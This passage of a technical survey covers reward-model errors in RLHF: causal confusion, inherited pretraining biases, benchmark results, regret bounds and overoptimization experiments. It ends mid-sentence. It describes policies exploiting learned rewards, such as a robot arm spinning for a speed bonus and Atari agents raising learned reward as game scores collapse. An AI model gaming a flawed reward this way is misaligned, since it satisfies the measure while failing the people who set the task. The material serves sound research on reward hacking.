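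In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The bonus mattered little in the training trajectories, but a spinning arm moves much faster than anything in them, and its bonus outweighed the reward lost by not reaching the target. A misleading feature with a small learned weight can therefore dominate the score if the feature can vary far more in use than it did in the data.

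Tien and colleagues then removed features that had no bearing on the true reward, and the reaching policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. For itch scratching, neither more comparisons nor a larger network produced a successful policy, but performance improved greatly when they supplied a ready-made feature for whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network settles on simple correlations involving a few variables before it finds a rule that combines many.

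Hiding relevant information from the reward model also had a large effect. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything the preferences depended on, and 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food. This information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task, since a policy that also could not observe the food succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward.

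*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure "reward confusion" and relates it to the CoinRun agent's mistake.

A reward model can fit its training data and be wrong elsewhere even when it learns from exact rewards, which are far more informative than comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes networks trained on the exact reward of each step in simple grid worlds. One learned reward closely matched the true reward on steps from the training environment, but inspection suggested that it computed something else. In a changed environment, it gave significantly different values and would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero. The exact labels didn't prevent this because the training environment contained no situation that would distinguish the learned rule from the true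 one.

These experiments are several years old. The robot-task reward models had two hidden layers and no pretraining, so they had to learn every useful feature from the comparisons. A reward model built from a language model already has features for many things that evaluators care about, and its scores also reflect biases that did not come from the evaluators.

### What the pretrained network brings

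The example with facts and citations also shows why the starting point matters. Winners and losers always differ by one fact and one citation, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If the weights for facts and citations start at (0, 0), they reach (1, 1) when the reward gap between winner and loser is 2. If they start at (−1, 1), they reach (0, 2) at the same gap, and the reward model ignores facts altogether. Both models fit the data equally well, because training doesn't change whatever the data leave undetermined. Real training is more complicated, since it changes the features as well as the weights, but it also starts from a network that has already been trained.

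Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such leftovers in ten leading open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. Of two reward models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one scored "LOVE" highest and the Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest.

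The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the question about the worst thing ever. Predicting text requires information about how common words are, but a word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer. Christian and colleagues suggest that this information carries over from the pretrained network into the reward.

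One of their findings looks more like causal confusion. Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, even as answers to a positive question. The researchers think the reward models learned to penalize the words themselves because they appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. On a website where volunteers rank things, people and concepts, "Black people" ranked about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

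The models agreed only moderately with the volunteers. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29, which means a model and the volunteers put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The reward models agreed more with each other, at 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The correlation with the volunteers is lower partly because they are not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. The disagreement among the reward models is harder to explain, since developers built them for much the same purpose.

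The 2025 study could not cleanly separate the effect of the pretrained network from that of the training data. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), separated them experimentally. It uses two categories from psychology, *agency*, which covers individual achievement ("freedom", "success"), and *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). On 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On 27 negative versions, such as those about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The language models that the reward models were built on showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction training.

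The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets reduced the final gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The researchers also trained reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with the other two. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also showed a striking gap despite training on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves the original network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

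"What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, so preferring "love" or "freedom" isn't an error in the way that preferring invented citations is. But the experiment shows that this preference came from the pretrained network, because the comparisons didn't determine it. The same can presumably happen when one of the answers is wrong.

### Why held-out accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they set aside before training. Those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same coincidences. If a misleading feature agrees with the evaluators' choices in 98% of all pairs, a reward model that uses only that feature will score about 98% on the held-out pairs. It will be wrong whenever the feature conflicts with true quality, but those pairs make up only about 2% of the test.

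In practice, such a small shortfall would be hard to notice. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Disagreement that large lowers every reward model's measured accuracy and can easily hide a two-point shortfall.

Higher validation accuracy may not mean a better reward. Tien and colleagues simulated evaluator noise and found that some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy and less training data. They also measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, a method that compares two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels over the situations in the training data, but further from it over the situations that the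 trained policies reached.

A better check would compare the learned reward with the true one in new situations, but developers learn a reward because they don't have the true one. According to Casper and colleagues, developers therefore usually train a policy on the learned reward and have people judge the policy's output. This is expensive, and the result depends on many details of the policy's training. The reward model also learned from people's approval, so the evaluation can share the faults of the training data.

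### Training new policies on an old reward

In robotics and games, researchers often train the reward model and the policy together, collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improves. A good final policy then seems to be evidence that the reward model is good too. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch. If the reward model has captured the task, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

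Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. With more training, the original policy did better by the true reward, but the new policies did worse. McKinney and colleagues think the longer training filled the dataset with good behaviour, leaving the reward model with few examples of how bad running turns into good running, which a new policy needs at the start.

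In a small grid world, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little about the other one. The reward models gave the other room arbitrary scores, some of them higher than any in the correct room. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. The original policy did not pursue those high scores, so its success had not tested whether they were correct.

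The paper lists the simplicity of its environments as a limitation, and longer training did not have the same effect in the grid worlds. Still, the test checks something that held-out accuracy can't, because a new policy tries different behaviours and receives scores that no comparison constrained.

### Harder and restyled comparisons

For language models, an easier test is to build comparisons that the usual data lack. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of its six categories, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. One category tests precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Another contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the reward model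 scores all the good answers above the wrong ones without favouring some good answers too strongly.

Leading models scored about 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench, the most widely used earlier test. Part of the drop may come from the format. If a reward model gets 90% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it will rank the right answer above three wrong ones only 73% of the time. But the format can't explain why scores vary so much between categories. In mid-2025 the best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but 66.3% on precise instructions. The related Skywork model that Rufus-Air uses to train its policy scored 50.0% on precise instructions.

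Another kind of test changes an answer's wording or style but not its quality. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites RewardBench inputs in ways that should preserve either their meaning or the ranking of the answers. There are 28 such transformations, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), and some target code, mathematics or safety prompts. All the top RewardBench models were brittle under minor changes. Language models wrote some of the paraphrases, so a few may have altered the meaning, though they looked reasonable in small manual checks.

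A reward model that relies on style can do well on ordinary pairs but fail style tests, which pair a plain, better answer with a more elaborate, worse one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three such tests. RM-Bench has a "hard" score that counts only pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including length, assertiveness and an appeal to authority. Arena-StyleConflict selects, from 140,000 human preferences, cases in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

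Formatting alone can change a reward model's score a lot. Christian and colleagues searched for short strings that one Gemma-based reward model would score highly as the greatest thing ever, and found that "LIFE" with stray formatting asterisks scored 9.4. The best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means evaluators would prefer the string with the asterisks more than 99% of the time.

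Researchers have studied length more than any other style feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of length bias from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. It also lists other biases that persist in state-of-the-art reward models, including overconfidence, agreement with the user and redundant whitespace. On RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between reward and length of about 0.27 to 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation alone doesn't prove an error, because longer answers are sometimes better.

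*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that all five reward models examined preferred the longer option on a set of questions about utilitarianism. Each extra token raised the log-odds of preferring an option by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by two to four. Yet the models' estimated accuracy for options of equal length was within three percentage points of their ordinary accuracy. Length affected many individual scores on these questions but didn't account for the models' overall success, which suggests that they had also learned something closer to the intended rule.

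### Where reward models generalize well

Many reward models are useful well beyond the comparisons that trained them. Malik and colleagues tested 113 of them by best-of-16 sampling on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts, had a correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on these tasks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained on them, which suggests that the older test no longer distinguished good reward models from better ones.

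Pretraining can prevent these errors as well as cause them. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at mathematics than ones built on Llama-based networks ten times the size. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and no clear trend in the preference data explained the difference. A network that already represents whether a calculation is correct doesn't have to learn this from a few thousand comparisons.

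The researchers also trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a version of Tulu 3, an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Policies trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did similarly well, averaging around 60.3, the score of a version of Tulu trained directly on the same preference data. A reward model with many measurable errors can evidently still improve a policy.

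This held only if the reward model suited the policy. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to help. High accuracy on a general benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular policy's answers.

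Some learned rewards also pass McKinney and colleagues' retraining test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in all three. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as those earlier ones.

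## How policy training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers do little harm while the policy rarely produces such answers. But training makes the policy produce more answers that score highly, whether or not they deserve to. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) calls the reward model's misspecification "decision-dependent" because optimizing the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

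### The generalization gap

Take a single prompt and write $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r^*(y)$ for the reward model's error on answer $y$, ignoring any constant offset between the two rewards. Suppose the answers that evaluators compared came from the reference policy. The reward model's average error on such answers, and its average error on the trained policy's answers, are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}|e(y)|, \qquad \varepsilon_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}|e(y)|.$$

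The reward model's *generalization gap* is $\varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$. Statisticians more often use the term for the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on fresh data from the same source. That difference, which held-out comparisons measure, can be close to zero even when $\varepsilon_\pi - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is large. In the three-answer example, the average error rose from 0.08 to 7.16 even though the reward model ranked every pair of the familiar kind correctly.

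Errors on the policy's own answers limit how much the designers can lose. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average learned reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy by the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best by the learned one. The *regret* of $\hat\pi$ is the true reward it gives up compared with $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

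The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned reward. The first and last brackets are at most the average error on the answers of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, respectively. Regret is therefore low if the reward model neither underrates the best policy's answers nor overrates the trained policy's answers, but a small $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ does not guarantee either condition.

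### How far the average error can grow

A simple bound connects the two averages. Multiply and divide each term by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, then replace every ratio with the largest one:

$$\varepsilon_\pi = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \left(\max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}.$$

If training makes no answer more than ten times as probable as before, the average error can grow at most tenfold. It grows that much only if all the error is on the answers whose probability grew most, as in the three-answer example. If every answer had the same error, the average would not change. The bound gives the worst case for a known $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ and ratio. The actual growth depends on how much training raises the probability of the answers with large errors.

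For text, the ratio can be very large, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A policy that makes each token of a 500-token answer 5% more probable makes the whole answer about 39 billion times as probable. The formula for the optimal policy also limits the ratio to at most $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest learned rewards. If $\Delta$ is 10, this limit is about 22,000 for $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{43}$ for $\beta = 0.1$.

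*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards. It bounds the average ratio between their probabilities, and the bound grows exponentially with the reward error divided by $\beta$. If the learned reward is off by at most one point everywhere, the bound is 7.4 with $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million with $\beta = 0.1$. Real policies may stay far below these bounds, but the bounds indicate how quickly a weaker penalty stops limiting the effect of a reward error.

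### Why the top scores belong to overrated answers

Errors and large ratios tend to coincide because training selects for high scores, and an answer can score high by being good or by being overrated. Suppose true reward and error are independent across the reference policy's answers, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is their sum. Among answers that score 4 points above average, the true reward is on average 2 points above its mean, and the other 2 points are error. The reward model therefore overrates, on average, the answers it scores highest, even though its errors average zero over all answers.

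The effect grows with the number of candidates. If a developer draws $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score exceeds its true reward by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true reward, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this formula for language models that propose changes to themselves and keep the best-measured one. It identifies the effect with what Smith and Winkler called the "optimizer's curse". In the bell-curve example, the winner of 16 draws is overrated by 1.25 points and the winner of 1,000 by 2.3.

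In that example, however, the winner's true reward rises by the same 1.25 and 2.3 points. Overrating alone leaves the policy worse than its score suggests, but still better than before. The true reward falls only if the errors grow faster than quality among the top scores or favour bad answers, which takes more than independent noise.

Selection can also do harm when most of the candidates are bad. Suppose every proposed change makes a system one point worse, the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, and developers accept only changes that appear to help. By the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the accepted changes are overrated by 1.53 points on average. They therefore appear to improve the system by about half a point on average, although each makes it one point worse.

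These examples involve random errors, but a systematic error can have the same effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), which concerns decisions in general, constructs a case in which analysts fit a straight line to the outcomes of treatments chosen evenly between 0 and 1. The line recommends treatment 1, where the true outcome is zero, even though its average squared error on the historical data can be arbitrarily small. Holding out part of the data for testing does not prevent this.

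### When a small error permits high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch*: a reward model with a low average error on its data distribution whose optimal policy has high regret. Let $D$ be the data distribution, $\varepsilon$ the average error under $D$, and $L$ a level of regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Their reassuring result applies when $D$ gives every possible input some probability:

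$$\text{for every } L > 0 \text{ there is an } \varepsilon_0 > 0 \text{ such that } \varepsilon \le \varepsilon_0 \text{ implies } \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) < L.$$

For any error $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which some reward model has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, but a policy that is optimal for that model has regret of at least $L$.

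Both results are easy to verify for a single prompt with true rewards from 0 to 1. If the least likely answer has probability $p_{\min}$ under $D$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no answer's error can exceed $\varepsilon / p_{\min}$, so regret is at most $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. For the warning, suppose a worthless answer has probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$, and its learned reward is raised to just above that of the best answer. The average error grows by only about $\varepsilon$, but the optimal policy now always gives the worthless answer.

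The reassuring result is of almost no practical use for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about $10^{2553}$ possible answers of 500 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-2553}$ or less. By the argument above, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error even smaller than that. The warning does apply to language models, because many worthless answers have tiny probabilities. But it shows only that a reward model with low error can lead to disaster, not that training tends to produce such reward models.

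Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist when the policy pays a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the single-prompt case, suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer one time in a million. With $\beta = 1$, a learned reward of 14.8 for that answer is enough to make the optimal policy give it at least half the time. The reward model's mistake has to be much larger than it would without the penalty, but it still adds only 0.000015 to the average error because the reference policy gives that answer so rarely.

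If learned rewards also have to lie between 0 and 1, the largest ratio is $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the average error can then grow at most 2.7-fold, so the penalty gives a real guarantee. The limit rises to 22,000-fold with $\beta = 0.1$, and the guarantee is weak again.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, quantify the trade-off for methods that choose among a reference policy's answers. They measure error by its root mean square under the reference policy, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, and define the *coverage* of a good policy $\pi^*$ as

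$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

This number is large if the reference policy seldom gives the answers that $\pi^*$ often gives. They prove that for every method of choosing answers, some combination of true reward, learned reward and good policy makes the regret at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. With $C = 10{,}000$ and an error of 0.01, this bound is a quarter of a point. A better method of choosing answers cannot remove this loss, because the learned reward lacks the information needed to avoid it.

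Their analysis of best-of-*n* sampling includes a positive result. Up to constants and logarithms, regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$$

for rewards on a fixed scale and $n$ somewhat larger than $C$. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that a good one is among them, so $C/n$ falls. The other term comes from the likelihood ratio. Best-of-*n* can return an answer only if it appears in the sample, which happens with probability at most $n$ times its reference probability. The mean squared error therefore grows at most $n$-fold, and its root at most $\sqrt n$-fold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which regret does grow at this rate, so there is a point beyond which extra computation makes the answers worse.

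They also prove a regret bound for a different regularizer, the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. It averages the squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1, so it penalizes a few very large ratios much more than the KL divergence does. Under this penalty, an answer's ratio rises in proportion to its score, not exponentially. With the best $\beta$, regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which matches the unavoidable loss, and further sampling never raises it above that bound. In the three-answer example, the $\chi^2$ penalty yields the correct answer 83% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but yields the overrated answer every time with $\beta$ at 0.06 or below. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, which developers may not know.

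*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the data that developers need. A greedy policy, which takes the highest-scoring answer, has a guarantee only if the data cover all the policies a candidate reward model might recommend. A pessimistic method, which marks down answers the data leave uncertain, needs coverage only of the best policy. But it also needs an advance estimate of how wrong the reward model might be, and a worst-case estimate can be too crude to be useful.

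The upper bounds in these results hold for any reward model with bounded scores. The lower bounds rest on chosen examples, which show that average error alone cannot give a better general guarantee. A particular reward model whose errors are harmless could still do much better than the guarantee.

### Heavy and light tails

Scalar reward models often have no fixed maximum score. In that case, whether a KL penalty still helps depends on how rare the largest errors are, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). A distribution has a *light tail*, as human heights do, if the probability of a value above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows. It has a *heavy tail*, as financial returns do, if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

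A policy could behave exactly like the reference policy except that it raises the total probability of answers with an error above $t$ to $10/t$. Each such answer gains more than $t$ points of undeserved reward, so the average learned reward rises by at least about 10. The table gives the KL divergence this requires if the reference policy gives such answers with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail).

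| Threshold $t$ | New probability of errors above $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, extreme answers are so improbable that making them even slightly common adds as much divergence as reward. With the heavy tail, the added divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward remains. The policy in the last row gains 10 points of reward with a divergence of 0.002, but 99.99% of its answers are the same as before, so its true quality has hardly changed.

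Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target $M$ and any $\delta > 0$, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference policy below $\delta$. If true reward has a light tail, such a policy's average true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that training fails to improve true reward, though the policy need not be worse than the one developers started with.

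If error and true reward are independent, both have light tails, and true reward has no upper limit, then by the theorem the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero. The bell-curve example meets these conditions, and its optimal policy under a KL penalty gains $1/\beta$ points each of true reward and error.

Even light-tailed errors can undermine selection for high scores if they are not independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote, in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one point of average quality get scores with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers are scored exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But among answers that score above 6, mediocre ones with lucky scores outnumber excellent ones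 by more than a million to one. The average true reward of answers above the threshold stays below 1 however high the threshold is, so stricter selection cannot raise average quality past that level.

Reward models that favour length or formatting also violate independence, because their errors depend on features that affect quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization in reward models that appear light-tailed.

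They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, roughly followed a bell curve across 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained only 0.026 points, which is very little for so much divergence. They could not search every sequence, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error but does not prove it. Even so, the heavy-tail theorem does not seem to describe these reward models on ordinary text. The theorem also shows only that certain policies exist, so training may not find them even where the tail is heavy.

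Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise observe that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping each score's sign. At the eighth power, a score of 1 stays at 1 while a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The transformation keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so accuracy on comparisons does not change. Quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It rose and levelled off under penalties based on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weigh large likelihood ratios more heavily.

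Their accompanying theorem bounds how much learned reward a policy can gain at a fixed Rényi divergence. It covers many heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as the $1/t^3$ tail in the table. It also concerns only the learned reward, and limiting the gain in undeserved score does not guarantee any gain in true reward. The evidence for a gain in true reward comes from the experiment.

### Bounds that allow for reward shift

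In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that when a policy trained on $n$ prompts is given new ones, its shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The result requires that reward be a weighted sum of fixed features and that the prompts increasingly cover the space of those features. The analysis also assumes that the true rewards are available during training, so it covers the policy's generalization across prompts but not reward model error.

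Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the learned reward to be wrong. They consider the difference between the score developers measure for a policy, including its KL penalty, and the score it would have under the true reward. They split this difference into three parts:

- *Sampling error* arises because developers test on finitely many prompts and answers. It shrinks as they add more.
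- *Clipping error* arises because training software often caps extreme likelihood ratios when it estimates the KL penalty, which changes the objective slightly.
- *Reward shift error* arises because the reward model learned from one distribution of prompts and answers, $D_{\text{train}}$, and now scores another, $D_\pi$.

The bound on reward shift error refines the likelihood-ratio bound by averaging the ratios instead of taking the largest:

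$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\Big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}}_{\text{coverage factor}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}}_{\text{error on training distribution}}.$$

It requires that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy never produce anything with zero probability under the training distribution, and that the coverage factor be finite. The error on the right is also measured against the true reward, so developers usually cannot calculate it from comparisons, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

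The theorem holds for any policy and reward model that satisfy its assumptions, so it applies to real training, but its bound soon becomes uninformative as the KL divergence grows. On a fixed set of prompts, the coverage factor is at least $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/2)$, so a KL divergence of 10 implies a factor of at least 148. Even if the reward model's error on its training distribution were only 0.01, the bound would be at least 1.48, but two rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. A policy that has moved this far might still have accurate scores, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

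Developers can reduce the reward shift term by improving the reward model on its training distribution, or by collecting comparisons of answers closer to those the policy now gives, which lowers the coverage factor. Adding test prompts does not reduce the term. Tang and colleagues separate the coverage factor into a part for answers and a part for prompts. Even if a policy stays close to the reference model, the reward error can be large when people ask it questions that the evaluators rarely saw.

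## Experiments that optimize a policy against a fixed reward model

The bounds on regret describe how much harm a reward model's errors could do. To measure the harm in practice, researchers freeze a reward model, train a policy against it, and track a second measure of quality not used in training. If the learned reward keeps rising while the second measure falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. Different studies have used a game's score, human judgement or another reward model as the second measure.

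### Atari games with a frozen reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips by the game's own reward, usually with an added penalty for ending the game. The agent and the reward model learned together, starting from human demonstrations. The schedule with the most comparisons supplied 6,800, many involving the agent's latest behaviour.

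They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, although a finished reward model ought to be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, with the learned reward rising dramatically while the game score plummeted. The published curves cover one run per game, so they show that this collapse can happen but not how often it does.

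Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score:

- The reward model failed to fit its data.
- The agent failed to maximize the learned reward.
- The labels were wrong.
- The evaluator wanted something other than a high score.

Having a program label the clips according to the game's reward mostly rules out the last two causes. The agents did raise the learned reward. The reward models had also fitted well, since in most games, including Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward tracked the true one over the original agent's play. The remaining explanation is that the reward models were accurate on the play they had learned from but not on what a new agent would try.

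Leike and colleagues reproduced the result in their research agenda and cited the study as a reason to evaluate the policy and the reward model separately. The learned reward shows whether the policy learned to maximize its objective, and the game score shows whether that objective matched the intended task. Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When evaluators kept labelling new behaviour, they could penalize each loophole as the agent found it.

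### Summaries that people judged

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judgement as the true reward in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, because language models have no game score. They trained a range of policies to write short summaries of Reddit posts, using a fixed early version of their reward model and different KL penalties. Hired labelers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries by the people who had written the posts.

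One policy reached a KL divergence of 250. The summaries were meant to stay under 48 tokens, so this is more than 5 per token. At that level, the policy had made its typical token over 150 times as probable as before.

Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. A shared taste for bad summaries among the labelers can't explain this, because they would then have approved of the final summaries too. Noise in their judgements may have contributed, since labelers and researchers agreed on only 77% of comparisons.

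The reward models' faults looked modest in ordinary tests. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest policy's reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edit also shortened the summary, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

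The same method worked well when Stiennon and colleagues stopped optimizing earlier. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Overoptimization also happens with rewards that aren't learned. When best-of-n sampling was used to optimize ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models.

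### A gold model in place of people

Human judgement is too expensive for measuring whole curves across dozens of reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they call the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The experiment had three steps:

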